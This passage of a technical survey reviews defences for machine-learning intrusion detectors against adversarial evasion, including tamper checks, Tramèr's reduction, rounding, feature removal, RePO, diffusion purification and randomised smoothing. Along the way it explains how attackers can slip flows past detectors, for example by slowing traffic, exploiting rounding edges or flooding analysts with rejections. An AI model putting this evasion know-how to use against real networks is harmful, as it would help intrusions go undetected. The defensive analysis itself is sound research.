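The forest missed almost no altered flows, but it flagged about 48,000 unaltered ones. Pawlicki acknowledges that the false-alarm rate needs work. In practice, a much smaller share of the flags would be correct, because altered flows would be rarer than in the test, where they made up about 1% of the total. On the network with 100 attacks among a million flows, the same rates would give 99 correct flags and about 90,000 wrong ones a day, even if the attacker altered every attack.

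The 99% also needs some caution because the same four algorithms produced the altered flows for training and testing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the forest would detect flows altered by a fifth. Some of the altered flows also failed to evade the classifier. After Pawlicki replaced impossible negative values with zeros, the Carlini-Wagner attack got only 59 of its 1,397 flows past the classifier, which had let 44 through before any alteration. The forest had learned to recognise the marks left by particular algorithms, whether or not the attack worked.

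Artifact, an older check that Feinman and colleagues designed for images, also looks inside the classifier. It estimates how densely the training data fill the region around the input in the last hidden layer, and reruns the classifier with random neurons switched off to measure how much its output varies. A logistic regression then turns the two measurements into a probability and uses it to decide whether the input is altered.

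### Position in the data and closeness to the boundary

*MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, computes two scores, each based on an expectation about attacks that have crossed the classifier's decision boundary. Such an attack should still lie near other attacks in the data, and it should be only just across the boundary because attackers keep their changes small.

For the first score, a second model judges the flow by its position, spreading labels from known flows to their neighbours and along clusters. Write p for the probabilities of "benign" and "attack" from this model, and q for the classifier's. The score is

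s₁ = ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If both models give the same probabilities, s₁ is zero. If the neighbours suggest an attack with probability 0.9 while the classifier gives 0.9 to "benign", s₁ is about 0.40.

For the second score, MANDA makes N copies of the flow, adds a little random noise to each and runs the classifier on all of them. With qᵢ for the probabilities that copy i receives,

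s₂ = (1/N) Σ ‖qᵢ‖ − ‖(1/N) Σ qᵢ‖

For inputs far from the boundary, the noise hardly changes the model's output, so s₂ stays near zero. If the model classifies half the copies as benign and half as attacks, each with probability 0.9, s₂ is about 0.20.

Either score can be used alone, with a threshold at its 95th percentile on unaltered flows. The full system feeds both scores into a logistic regression trained on altered and unaltered examples. On NSL-KDD, in the task of separating denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic, MANDA caught 98.41% of Carlini-Wagner examples with a false-alarm rate of 5%. On CICIDS2017, it caught as many as 98.50% at the same false-alarm rate. The attacker knew everything about the classifier but had only black-box access to MANDA.

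These figures are better than Pawlicki's, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. A 5% false-alarm rate would still mean about 50,000 wrongly flagged flows a day on the example network. The altered flows were only partly realistic. Wang and colleagues call them problem-space examples because the changes left categorical features alone and kept correlated features together. They acknowledge that some of the flows may still be invalid or have lost their function.

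The first expectation is the weak point of the design. When the attacker in the autoencoder example sent the same malicious packets at half speed, the flow exactly matched normal traffic. Its neighbours would be benign flows and it could lie far from the boundary, so both scores could be low. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, arguing that a flow which looks benign and no longer resembles its own class has stopped being an attack. But flow features leave out most of what packets contain, so a flow can look benign and still do harm.

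### Reconstruction and prediction sets

*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection System with GAN* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2020) uses a bidirectional generative adversarial network, which adds an encoder to the usual generator and discriminator. A detector can then encode a flow, rebuild it with the generator and measure the reconstruction error, much as with an autoencoder.

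The meaning of a large error depends on the training data. A network trained only on benign flows detects anomalies. One trained on unaltered flows, both benign and malicious, can detect tampering, though it may also flag unaltered attacks of a new kind.

Conformal prediction measures uncertainty by replacing the classifier's single answer with a set of possible labels. In a common version, the operator sets aside labelled flows for calibration and records one minus the probability that the classifier gave each flow's correct label. With 99 such flows and a permitted error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th-smallest value. If that value is 0.30, the set for a new flow contains every label with a probability of at least 0.70. The system accepts a flow with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, which gets one label, and rejects a flow with 0.55 and 0.45, which gets none. With a higher cut-off, the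 second flow might get both labels, and the system would also reject it.

The set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time on average, provided that new flows come from the same source as the calibration flows, which altered flows do not. If an attack is altered enough for the classifier to give "benign" a probability of 0.95, the method would accept that label as confident and miss the attack. Like MANDA's second score, the method therefore works best on altered attacks that remain close to the decision boundary.

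In *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2024) added a conformal layer to botnet detectors they had already retrained on altered flows. Their aim is to let someone investigate an uncertain flow before the system gives a wrong answer. The layer rejected 58.20% of incorrect predictions on the ISCX dataset and 98.94% on ISOT. An operator also needs to know what share of correct predictions the layer rejects, because a layer that rejected every flow would score 100%. The two results differ so much that it is hard to predict how the layer would do on a third network.

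### Detect and Reject

The classifier itself can also detect altered inputs. In *Detect & Reject for Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Debicha, Debatty and colleagues (2021) trained models to recognise a third class, "adversarial", alongside normal traffic and attacks. The system rejects any input assigned to that class.

Debicha and colleagues tested the idea against transfer attacks on NSL-KDD. They split the training data in half, using one half to train a neural network as the attacker's substitute model and the other to train the targets. The targets were a support vector machine, a decision tree, a logistic regression, a random forest and linear discriminant analysis (which draws a straight boundary between the classes), plus a majority vote of all five. They then generated FGSM and PGD adversarial examples against the neural network and sent them to the targets.

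All five models lost accuracy, though less than the neural network did, and the two tree-based models lost least. Voting didn't protect the ensemble. (NSL-KDD has no timestamps or flow IDs, which may be why this forest did better than the one tested by Raj and colleagues.)

Debicha and colleagues then added PGD examples to the targets' training data under the new label. All five models withstood the transferred attacks better, and the decision tree and random forest detected the largest share of the altered traffic. The paper presents these results only in charts, and its text gives no false-alarm rate. The test attacks were PGD and FGSM, its one-step version, so they were very similar to the examples used in training.

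Debicha's later paper *TAD* (2022) compares a single check with several placed at different points in the intrusion detector. Yumlembam and colleagues report that it found an advantage in using several checks in parallel. His thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (2023), concludes that detecting altered traffic is an efficient defence, but that this second line of defence makes the model more complex.

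### Attacks that the checks were not built for

A detector's performance can change a lot with the kind of alteration. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) retested MANDA and an adapted version of Artifact, first against three standard gradient attacks and then against altered flows that stay close to the statistics of real traffic, which neither detector was designed for. The table gives the ROC AUC for telling altered flows from unaltered ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier is always a network with one hidden layer, and the ranges cover three versions of each kind of attack.

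| Dataset | Artifact, standard attacks | Artifact, new kind | MANDA, standard attacks | MANDA, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.72–0.76 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.86–0.89 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.99 | 0.92–0.97 |

Artifact's performance fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. MANDA held up much better, perhaps because its first score depends more on where a flow lies than on how it got there. The abstract says that AUC fell by at least 0.267, but in the tables that is the largest fall for MANDA, and in one case its AUC rose slightly.

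The new alterations were weaker than plain FGSM against an unguarded classifier. On UNSW-NB15, they reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 65.7%, while FGSM reduced it to 16.4%. Filtering the traffic with MANDA first raised accuracy under FGSM to 62.2% but lowered it under the new alterations to 46.8%, apparently because MANDA removed many flows that the classifier would have handled correctly and let through many that fooled it.

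The table shows that a high AUC on FGSM and PGD is weak evidence of how well a detector handles other alterations. It doesn't show what a real attacker could achieve, because Kumar and colleagues altered features and sent no packets. The ranking of detectors also varies between studies. Kumar and colleagues found that Artifact beat MANDA on the standard attacks in two of the three datasets, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' result, and attribute this to differences in data preparation or implementation.

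### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing a suspicious input is harder, compared with working out its correct label, than it seems.

Suppose a system can either label an input or reject it. Tramèr calls it robust at distance ε for a given input if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still gives the right label. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, since otherwise a system could succeed by rejecting everything. From any such system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

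1. Run the original system. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.
3. If there is none, guess.

An example with one feature shows why this works. Suppose an attack has a packet rate of 0.80 and the system is robust at a distance of 0.20, so it labels every rate from 0.60 to 1.00 as an attack or rejects it. The attacker lowers the rate by half that distance, to 0.70, and the system rejects the flow. The new classifier then searches from 0.60 to 0.80 for an input that the system accepts. It will find one, because the system accepts the original flow at 0.80. The whole range lies within 0.20 of the original, so any accepted input in it is labelled "attack", and the new classifier gives the flow that label.

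With many features, the search in the second step can take impossibly long, so the construction is not a practical defence. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data has limited progress on robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power has. A claim of robust detection at ε should therefore surprise researchers as much as a claim of robust classification at ε/2.

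The reverse also holds. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system robust at ε by rejecting any input that has another input within ε/2 with a different label. This system can reject more unaltered inputs, because its accuracy on clean data may be no higher than the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Tramèr applied the first result to 14 published detection methods for images. The claimed results for twelve of them, including Artifact, implied a classifier more robust than any then known. For example, one method's claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

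Tramèr's bound on a system's error under attack also applies to MANDA. On NSL-KDD, the bound is the sum of MANDA's false-alarm rate (5%), its miss rate (1.59%) and the classifier's error on clean data (9.36%). If the Carlini-Wagner attack was the worst case, MANDA's result therefore implies a classifier with about 84% accuracy under attacks at half the distance. It is harder to judge whether that is implausibly high than it is for images, because experiments on intrusion detection use many different attack budgets and constraints.

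The theorem doesn't show that detection is impossible, or that any particular claim is false. A method's designers may have achieved a breakthrough without noticing, and slow computation may turn out to help. A check that fails in the worst case can still catch attackers who use standard tools and don't know about it.

The proof also requires a true distance, which is the same in both directions. An attacker can add padding or delay to traffic more easily than remove them, so the theorem may not cover a budget defined by what the attacker can do.

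In evasion, the attacker alters malicious flows so that they will be labelled "benign". If the operator treats every rejection as an alert, a system that rejects altered attacks is already a classifier that detects them, at the full distance ε and with no search. Its false alarms are the benign flows that it rejects or labels as attacks. The separate label for rejections may help an analyst recognise an attempt to hide, but it doesn't make detection any easier. Tamper checks should therefore be compared with adversarial training at the same false-alarm rate.

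### What happens to rejected flows

The effect of rejecting a flow depends on where the system sits in the network. Wang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both describe an intrusion detector that passively monitors a copy of the traffic. On such a system, rejecting a flow removes a row of numbers from the classifier's input, but the packets still reach their destination. If nobody looks at the rejected row, the attack succeeds without raising an alert. Accuracy measured on the remaining flows hides this failure because it leaves out the discarded attacks.

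Someone or something therefore has to handle the rejected flows. A 5% false-alarm rate produces 50,000 false alarms for each day of traffic, and an analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than 800 hours. Blocking the flows automatically would cut off one ordinary connection in twenty. *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness* (2023) automates the review by adding a conventional machine-learning detector to the deep-learning one and the tamper check, so that a second model can judge the suspect flows. This helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and Debicha and colleagues' transfer attacks show that different kinds of model often do.

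An operator can also reduce the load by running the check only on flows that the classifier labels benign, since the others raise an alert anyway. This saves very little on a network where nearly all traffic is benign.

Attackers can exploit rejection as well. Kumar and colleagues point out that an attacker may alter benign traffic so that the system classes it as malicious, and that blocking it can amount to a denial-of-service attack on the network's own users. A tamper check gives the attacker another way to cause this. Provoking rejections is easier than evasion because the flows don't have to do any harm, which frees them from most of the constraints on a real attack. A stream of harmless flows close to the decision boundary could fill the analysts' queue and delay their review of a real intrusion.

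Automatically dropping rejected flows also gives attackers the kind of feedback that NetMasquerade learned from. Alatwi and Morisset describe how attackers can use this feedback to adjust a few features at a time until a flow gets through.

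## Input transformation: rounding, reconstruction and purification

Input transformation changes every flow before the detector classifies it, aiming to remove the attacker's alterations while preserving the evidence of the attack. Unlike a tamper check, it rejects no flows, so nobody has to deal with rejected ones. If g is the transformation, h the detector, x a malicious flow and x′ its altered version, the defender wants h(g(x′)) = h(x).

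An operator can put the transformation g in front of an existing detector without retraining the detector, and many transformations need no examples of altered traffic. But g can't separate an attacker's changes from ordinary differences between flows, so a transformation strong enough to erase the attacker's changes will also blur those differences.

### Methods from image classification

Most of these methods were first developed for images. In 2017, Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing, which reduces the detail in an image before a neural network classifies it. One version rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. This removes small changes but leaves the picture recognisable.

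*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared five transformations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Rounding reduced each colour to eight levels, and JPEG compression discarded fine detail in a similar way. A third method averaged the network's predictions over 30 random crops of the image. The other two methods rebuilt the image. Total variance minimisation kept a random half of the pixels and looked for the smoothest picture that fitted them. Image quilting assembled a new picture from a library of a million small patches of unaltered photographs.

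When the attacker knew the network's parameters, cropping let the network classify 40% to 60% of the altered images correctly, and the two rebuilding methods 30% to 40%, compared with 76% for unaltered images. Training the network on transformed images improved the defences, and the best then stopped 60% of attacks by those who knew the parameters and 90% by those who didn't. However, none of these attackers knew that a transformation was in place.

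### What carries over to network flows

An image can lose a lot of detail and still be recognisable because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. A flow's features have no neighbours, and a small difference in one of them may be all that separates a scan from an ordinary connection. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) argues that surveys of image attacks and defences don't apply to network detectors, whose features depend on one another and can take only certain values. Rounding works on a row of numbers, as does hiding some values and rebuilding them from the rest, but cropping and quilting have no obvious counterpart.

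The type of feature makes a big difference. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, altered flows from three datasets with seven feature-space attacks and checked whether the altered flows could exist. Every flow altered by FGSM, the basic iterative method or DeepFool failed three of his tests because it had a value outside the range seen in the data, a fraction in a binary feature, and several mutually exclusive categories switched on at once, such as two protocols. One altered flow lasted −22 seconds, and another had a time-to-live of 474, above the packet field's maximum of 255.

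Rounding a binary feature to 0 or 1 undoes any change smaller than 0.5 and leaves clean traffic unchanged. On UNSW-NB15, FGSM changed 196 inputs per flow. Only about 37 of these were numerical, and nearly all the others were binary features that encoded categories, so rounding would undo most of the changes. But sensors never record fractional values for these features, such as a flow that is part TCP and part UDP, so rounding them protects only against laboratory attacks. Most of what a real attacker can change is in the numerical features, where rounding works much less well.

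### Rounding numerical features

Suppose the operator of the linear detector rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The table lists duration, bytes and packet rate, and the detector raises an alert when its score is above zero.

| Flow | Before rounding | Score | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.25 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.37, 0.53, 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.25 |
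| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Benign flow A | 0.35, 0.45, 0.65 | −0.30 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Benign flow B | 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 | −0.25 |

Rounding undoes the smaller attack. Against the larger one, it removes the changes to bytes and packet rate but increases the change to duration from 0.10 to 0.25. The altered flow still passes as benign. Rounding raises the smallest budget that evades the detector only from 0.067 to 0.075. An attacker who sends the same packets more slowly now has to stretch the flow by 25% instead of 15%.

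Rounding makes some attacks easier to hide. A malicious flow with the values (0.37, 0.60, 0.80) scores 0.26, and without rounding an attacker needs a budget of about 0.043 to disguise it. With rounding, its duration of 0.37 is just below the rounding edge at 0.375, so raising it by slightly more than 0.005 is enough.

In general, rounding concentrates an attack on fewer features without making it smaller on average. If feature values are spread evenly and rounded to steps of 0.25, an attacker who raises all of them by 0.1 pushes 40% across a rounding boundary. Each of those jumps by 0.25, so the average change is still 0.1. Rounding works well only where values cluster far from the boundaries, as zeros and ones do.

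Rounding also causes false alarms on clean traffic. Benign flow A now triggers one, and retraining the detector on rounded data wouldn't help, because flow A and the original attack round to the same three numbers. The altered attack and benign flow B also round to the same numbers, so no detector could catch the attack without flagging flow B. A finer grid would separate these pairs again, but it would also let more of the attacker's changes through.

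### Removing features that the attacker controls

Deleting a feature is the most drastic transformation. If the detector never uses packet timing, no change to packet timing, however large, can fool it. The defender has to retrain the detector without the feature, but needs no altered examples.

In the CTU-13 botnet experiment by Apruzzese and colleagues, removing the altered features protected a random forest much better than retraining did. But it also lowered the forest's recall on unaltered traffic by eight points, and an operator would face that loss whether or not anyone was trying to evade the detector.

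Removing features is harder than it sounds because some depend on others. If the operator of the linear detector drops only duration, an attacker who slows down still lowers the packet rate, which had the largest weight. Dropping both leaves only bytes, which are 0.60 for the attack and 0.50 for benign flow B. That difference is weak evidence, and the attacker can change the byte count by adding padding or leaving data out.

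The features that attacks exploit also tend to be useful for detection. On UNSW-NB15, Merzouk found only one feature that all seven attacks altered. It counts recent connections between the same two addresses, and he notes that it is relevant to detecting probes and denial-of-service attacks. Removing features is therefore easiest to justify for fields such as timestamps and flow IDs, which contain little information about behaviour.

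### Hiding features at random

A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild an undamaged input from a damaged copy. A defender can pass the rebuilt flow to a classifier or raise an alarm when the reconstruction error is high.

Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, chose the second option. Their method, Reconstruction from Partial Observation (RePO), is thus an anomaly detector with a transformation at its input. It learns from benign traffic alone by minimising

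Loss = (1/N) Σ ‖F(xᵢ ⊙ rᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is one of N training inputs, F is the network, and rᵢ is a random mask of zeros and ones. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature by its mask entry, so a zero hides the feature. The mask hides 75% of the features on average, and the network must reconstruct the whole input from the rest.

The mask stops the network from copying its input, as the small code does in an ordinary autoencoder. If the mask hides the packet rate of the original attack, the network has to estimate it from duration and bytes. Because the network was trained only on benign traffic, it might estimate 0.40 when the true value is 0.80, which is a large error.

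A mask can also hide information the network needs to rebuild a harmless flow, making the flow look suspicious. An extended version, RePO+, therefore runs 100 differently masked copies of each input. It divides the 100 reconstruction errors into five groups of 20, keeps the smallest in each group, and adds these five together.

Hashemi and Keller trained on the Monday traffic of CICIDS2017, which is all benign, and tested on the other four days. The packet version takes 29 header fields from each of 20 consecutive packets. They compared it with two forms of Kitsune, one using autoencoders and the other a Gaussian mixture. They compared the flow version with a bidirectional generative adversarial network (BiGAN) and with DAGMM, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian mixture. The figures are averages over eleven kinds of attack.

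| Detector | Reads | Caught, unaltered (1% false alarms) | Caught, altered (10% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO+ | Packets | 34.8% | 62.1% |
| Kitsune, Gaussian mixture | Packets | 0.4% | 16.6% |
| Kitsune, autoencoders | Packets | 5.7% | Not tested |
| RePO+ | Flows | 25.5% | 47.0% |
| BiGAN | Flows | 15.1% | 35.7% |
| DAGMM | Flows | 4.9% | 35.2% |

The attack on the packet version was fairly realistic. The attacker had a copy of the detector with all its parameters and modified the traffic packet by packet by changing delays, splitting packets or inserting fake ones that the victim would ignore. RePO+'s detection rate fell by 2.36%, compared with 26.74% for Kitsune with the Gaussian mixture.

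These are large improvements over weak baselines. RePO+ still missed about two-thirds of unaltered attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test on altered attacks allowed a rate of 10% because the other detectors caught too little at 1%. On the network with a million flows a day, a 10% rate would produce 100,000 false alerts daily.

It's also unclear why RePO+ held up so well. Hashemi and Keller's more convincing explanation is that the deployed detector and the attacker's copy draw different masks, so a packet that got past the copy may fail on the real network. An attacker could prepare for this by testing each packet against many sets of masks. Hashemi and Keller also argue that some of the 100 masks will hide the attacker's changes and make them useless, but RePO+ keeps only the smallest error in each group, so the attacker needs just one favourable mask out of 20.

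### Purification with diffusion models

Purification uses a generative model to rebuild each input so that it resembles the training data. *FlowPure* (2025), a paper on purifying images, describes this as projecting altered inputs onto the learned distribution of clean data. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to purify network flows, and believed they were the first to do so.

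A diffusion model adds noise to an input in small steps and then removes it again. The state after t steps of noise is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z, where ᾱ_t = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − β_t)

Here x₀ is the flow as it arrives, altered or not, and z is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each β sets the amount of noise added in one step. In the standard setting, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. By step 44, the formula has multiplied every feature by 0.988 and added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A packet rate of 0.70 becomes 0.69, give or take 0.15. By step 1,000, the result is almost entirely noise.

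Removing the noise requires a neural network with parameters θ. In training, the network receives a record with noise added up to a random step, predicts that noise, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error. It sees no adversarial examples. In use, it takes one step back at a time by drawing from

p(x_{t−1} | x_t) = N(μ_θ(x_t, t), Σ_θ(x_t, t))

N is a normal distribution with covariance Σ_θ and a mean μ_θ computed from the network's estimate of the noise. After t reverse steps, the rebuilt flow goes to the classifier.

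Merzouk and colleagues attribute the defence to dilution, in which noise masks the attacker's changes, but dilution can't fully explain it. Suppose a model adds up 196 features with equal weights. An FGSM change of 0.03 in each feature shifts the total by 5.9, while random noise of 0.15 per feature mostly cancels out and typically shifts it by only 2.1. The noise would not hide the attack, so the defence probably works mainly because the learned reversal replaces odd combinations of values with plausible ones.

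The defender has to decide how many steps to apply, because too few leave the attacker's changes in place and too many also erase most of the original data. Merzouk and colleagues choose the number of steps at which the classifier is most accurate on adversarial examples.

On UNSW-NB15, the classifier was 86% accurate on clean test data, and FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.03 reduced this to 2%. After 44 steps of adding noise and 44 steps of removing it, accuracy was 78% on the attacked data and had fallen to 80% on the clean data. With more than 90 steps, the two accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, but both kept falling as steps were added, and after 600 steps the classifier was no longer usable.

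The table shows the accuracy after purification for five attacks, in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3 ± 0.6 | 80.4 ± 0.4 |
| JSMA | 80.2 ± 0.5 | 79.8 ± 0.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 78.2 ± 0.5 | 78.4 ± 0.5 |
| FGSM | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 78.4 ± 0.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.9 ± 2 | 75.8 ± 0.8 |

The method's main attraction is that one purifier, trained without any of these attacks, worked against all five. The size of the changes each attack makes may explain part of the spread in results. In Merzouk's thesis, DeepFool's largest change to a UNSW-NB15 flow averaged 0.01, against 0.20 for Carlini-Wagner. But JSMA's averaged 0.29, and the purifier still worked well against it.

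Each figure in the table comes from the step that worked best against that attack. On UNSW-NB15, the best step was 17 for Carlini-Wagner and about 45 for FGSM. An operator has to pick one step without knowing which attack will come, so some results would be lower in practice.

### Noise level and the size of the attack

Merzouk and colleagues also claim that the best amount of noise depends on the size of the attack, not on how finely the model divides the noise into steps. The best stopping step differed between models with 100 and 1,000 steps, but the total noise variance at those steps was fairly similar, between 0.012 and 0.036. Since the attack's budget, ε, was 0.03, they conclude that the best variance approaches ε.

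This match is probably a coincidence. Variance is in squared units and ε is not, so measuring every feature in units half as large would double ε and quadruple the variance. Standard deviation is in the same units as ε, and for the best noise it was between 0.11 and 0.19, roughly four to six times ε.

The paper's most accurate purifier doesn't fit the rule either. It adds noise with a variance of 0.0001 at every step, and did best after 43 steps on UNSW-NB15, with 81% accuracy, and after 23 steps on NSL-KDD. The total variance is then only 0.0043 and 0.0023, respectively. The best amount of noise evidently depends on the noise schedule as well as the attack.

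The weaker claim, that larger attacks need more noise, has better support. When the attack budget rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the best stopping step came later, and accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.3% on UNSW-NB15 and from 79.5% to 77.5% on NSL-KDD. The experiment tested budgets only up to 0.05, half the largest that Raj and colleagues and elShehaby and Matrawy used against undefended detectors.

### Limits of the experiment

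The attacks changed every feature, which may be an easy case for a purifier, although Merzouk and colleagues present it as the worst case for the defender. If the experiment encoded categories as Merzouk's thesis did, most of the altered inputs were zeros and ones shifted by 0.03. Rounding would have undone those shifts without reducing accuracy on clean data, but the paper doesn't compare the purifier with rounding. A realistic attack would change a few related features by larger amounts, without leaving fractional values.

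The attacks also targeted only the classifier, so the results don't show how well the purifier works against an attacker who knows it is there.

The six-point loss of accuracy on clean data could mean more missed attacks, more false alarms or both. If accuracy on benign flows fell by the same six points, the example network would have about 60,000 more false alerts a day. That is a lot of extra alerts for a defence that is needed only when someone tries to evade the detector.

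### Delay

Merzouk and colleagues name processing time as a main obstacle, especially for a detector that sits in the path of the traffic, but they don't measure it. Judging by their network sizes, purification multiplies the computation per flow by roughly 280. The diffusion network has ten layers of 960 units, or nearly 9 million weights, and each flow passes through it 44 times. The classifier has about 1.4 million weights and runs once.

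The computing load of purification needn't matter on a small network. A million flows a day is about 12 a second on average, which an ordinary processor could purify. A busy link may carry thousands of times as many, and a flood of tiny flows would increase the load just when the operator most needs the detector. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns images, calls diffusion purification impractical for real-time defence.

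The 44 steps also have to run in sequence, whereas the 100 masked copies in RePO+ can run in parallel. Hashemi and Keller measured 17,550 flows per second on one graphics processor. The packet version handled 3,285 packets per second when it scored every packet, and 65,700 when it scored each block of 20 packets once, with almost the same detection rate.

### Whether cleaning can erase an attack

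A purifier moves inputs towards its training data, so the choice of training data is critical. The toy autoencoder from the section on anomaly detectors was trained only on normal traffic, and it rebuilt the original attack as (0.45, 0.45, 0.40). This large change was useful as an alarm but would be harmful in a purifier, because the linear detector gives the rebuilt flow a score of −1.25 and so passes as benign an attack that it used to catch easily.

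A purifier therefore has to learn from attacks as well as benign flows. UNSW-NB15 makes this easy because more than half of its test records are attacks. On a network with 100 attacks among a million flows, a purifier trained on all the traffic would learn almost nothing about attacks and might turn rare ones into ordinary traffic. Merzouk and colleagues report accuracy over the whole test set, which can stay high even if purification makes the detector miss a rare attack class.

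Image purification is meant to recover the original from an altered version. But when an attacker slows down a port scan, there is no original to recover, because the sensor accurately recorded a slow scan. To help detect it, the purifier would have to turn that record into one of a fast scan, which it is unlikely to do if slow connections are common in its training data.

An attacker can go further and generate traffic that already resembles the training data, which leaves the purifier nothing to remove. In *Diff-DDoS*, Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on normal records of texts, calls and internet use from mobile-phone cells in Milan, then used it to produce attack records that stay close to normal. Detectors trained on crude synthetic attacks lost between 47% and 100% of their F1 score on these records, depending on the scenario. The attacks were mild changes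 to generated records, such as raising internet activity to two to five times its usual level, and nobody ran them on a live network. As a defence, Hussain and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training that steers the diffusion model towards attacks the detector scores as harmless, then trains the detector on them.

Purification can harm a classifier even without an attacker. According to *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), a diffusion purifier for images can do this when new data differ slightly from the training data, and clean accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem. Network traffic often differs from the training data, so a purifier may make a harmless flow from a newly installed application look like a different kind of traffic.

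The rebuilt flow may also be impossible. Adding noise and reversing it treats every feature as a continuous number, so the result can have a fractional protocol value, or a packet rate that doesn't match its packet count and duration. The classifier learned from valid flows and may judge impossible ones badly, even though nobody has to send the rebuilt flow as an attacker must send theirs. Rounding the categories and recalculating the dependent features afterwards would be an easy repair. Another option is a diffusion model designed for tables that mix categories and numbers, such as TabDDPM, which Hussain and colleagues used to generate attacks.

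Purification of network traffic is still a young field. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) lists tests of diffusion purification on images, 3D shapes, text and audio, but calls it only a potential direction for intrusion detection. It adds that a purifier for network traffic must remove noise while preserving the rules of the protocol and the meaning of the attack. The experiment by Merzouk and colleagues did not measure whether purification preserved either one.

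## Random noise at the input and the guarantee it gives

Rounding and purification stopped some of the attacks researchers tried, but neither comes with a proof that a better attack would fail. Randomised smoothing has such a proof for altered flows within a limited distance of the original. The defender makes many copies of a flow, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the most common label. The noise is usually much larger than the attacker's change, so the original and altered flows produce similar sets of noisy copies and tend to get the same label.

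### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move an input without changing its majority label. Call the ordinary detector f and the smoothed one g. Then

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + σz) = c) is largest

Here x is the flow, z is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, and σ sets the noise level. The smoothed label stays the same for every altered flow that is closer to x than

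R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

This radius is a total distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so it is much stricter than a per-feature budget of the same size. If an attacker changes 78 features equally, each can move by only 0.036 within a radius of 0.32.

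The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the flow, with 90% of them on the "attack" side of the detector's boundary. Altering the flow moves the whole cloud, and the label changes once half the cloud has crossed. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary, with the attacker moving the flow straight towards it. The cloud's centre is then 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, or 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. A shift of 0.25 would still leave 61% of the copies on the original side. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works internally, so it applies to a forest as well as to a neural network.

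Smoothing does not move the decision boundary of a linear detector. The original attack in the earlier example lies 0.107 from the boundary. With σ = 0.25, the detector classifies about 67% of its noisy copies as attacks, and the formula gives a radius equal to that distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that the two are equal for every linear classifier. The certificate therefore measures how robust the linear detector already was. On a neural network with an irregular boundary, smoothing can also move the boundary.

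### What the guarantee covers

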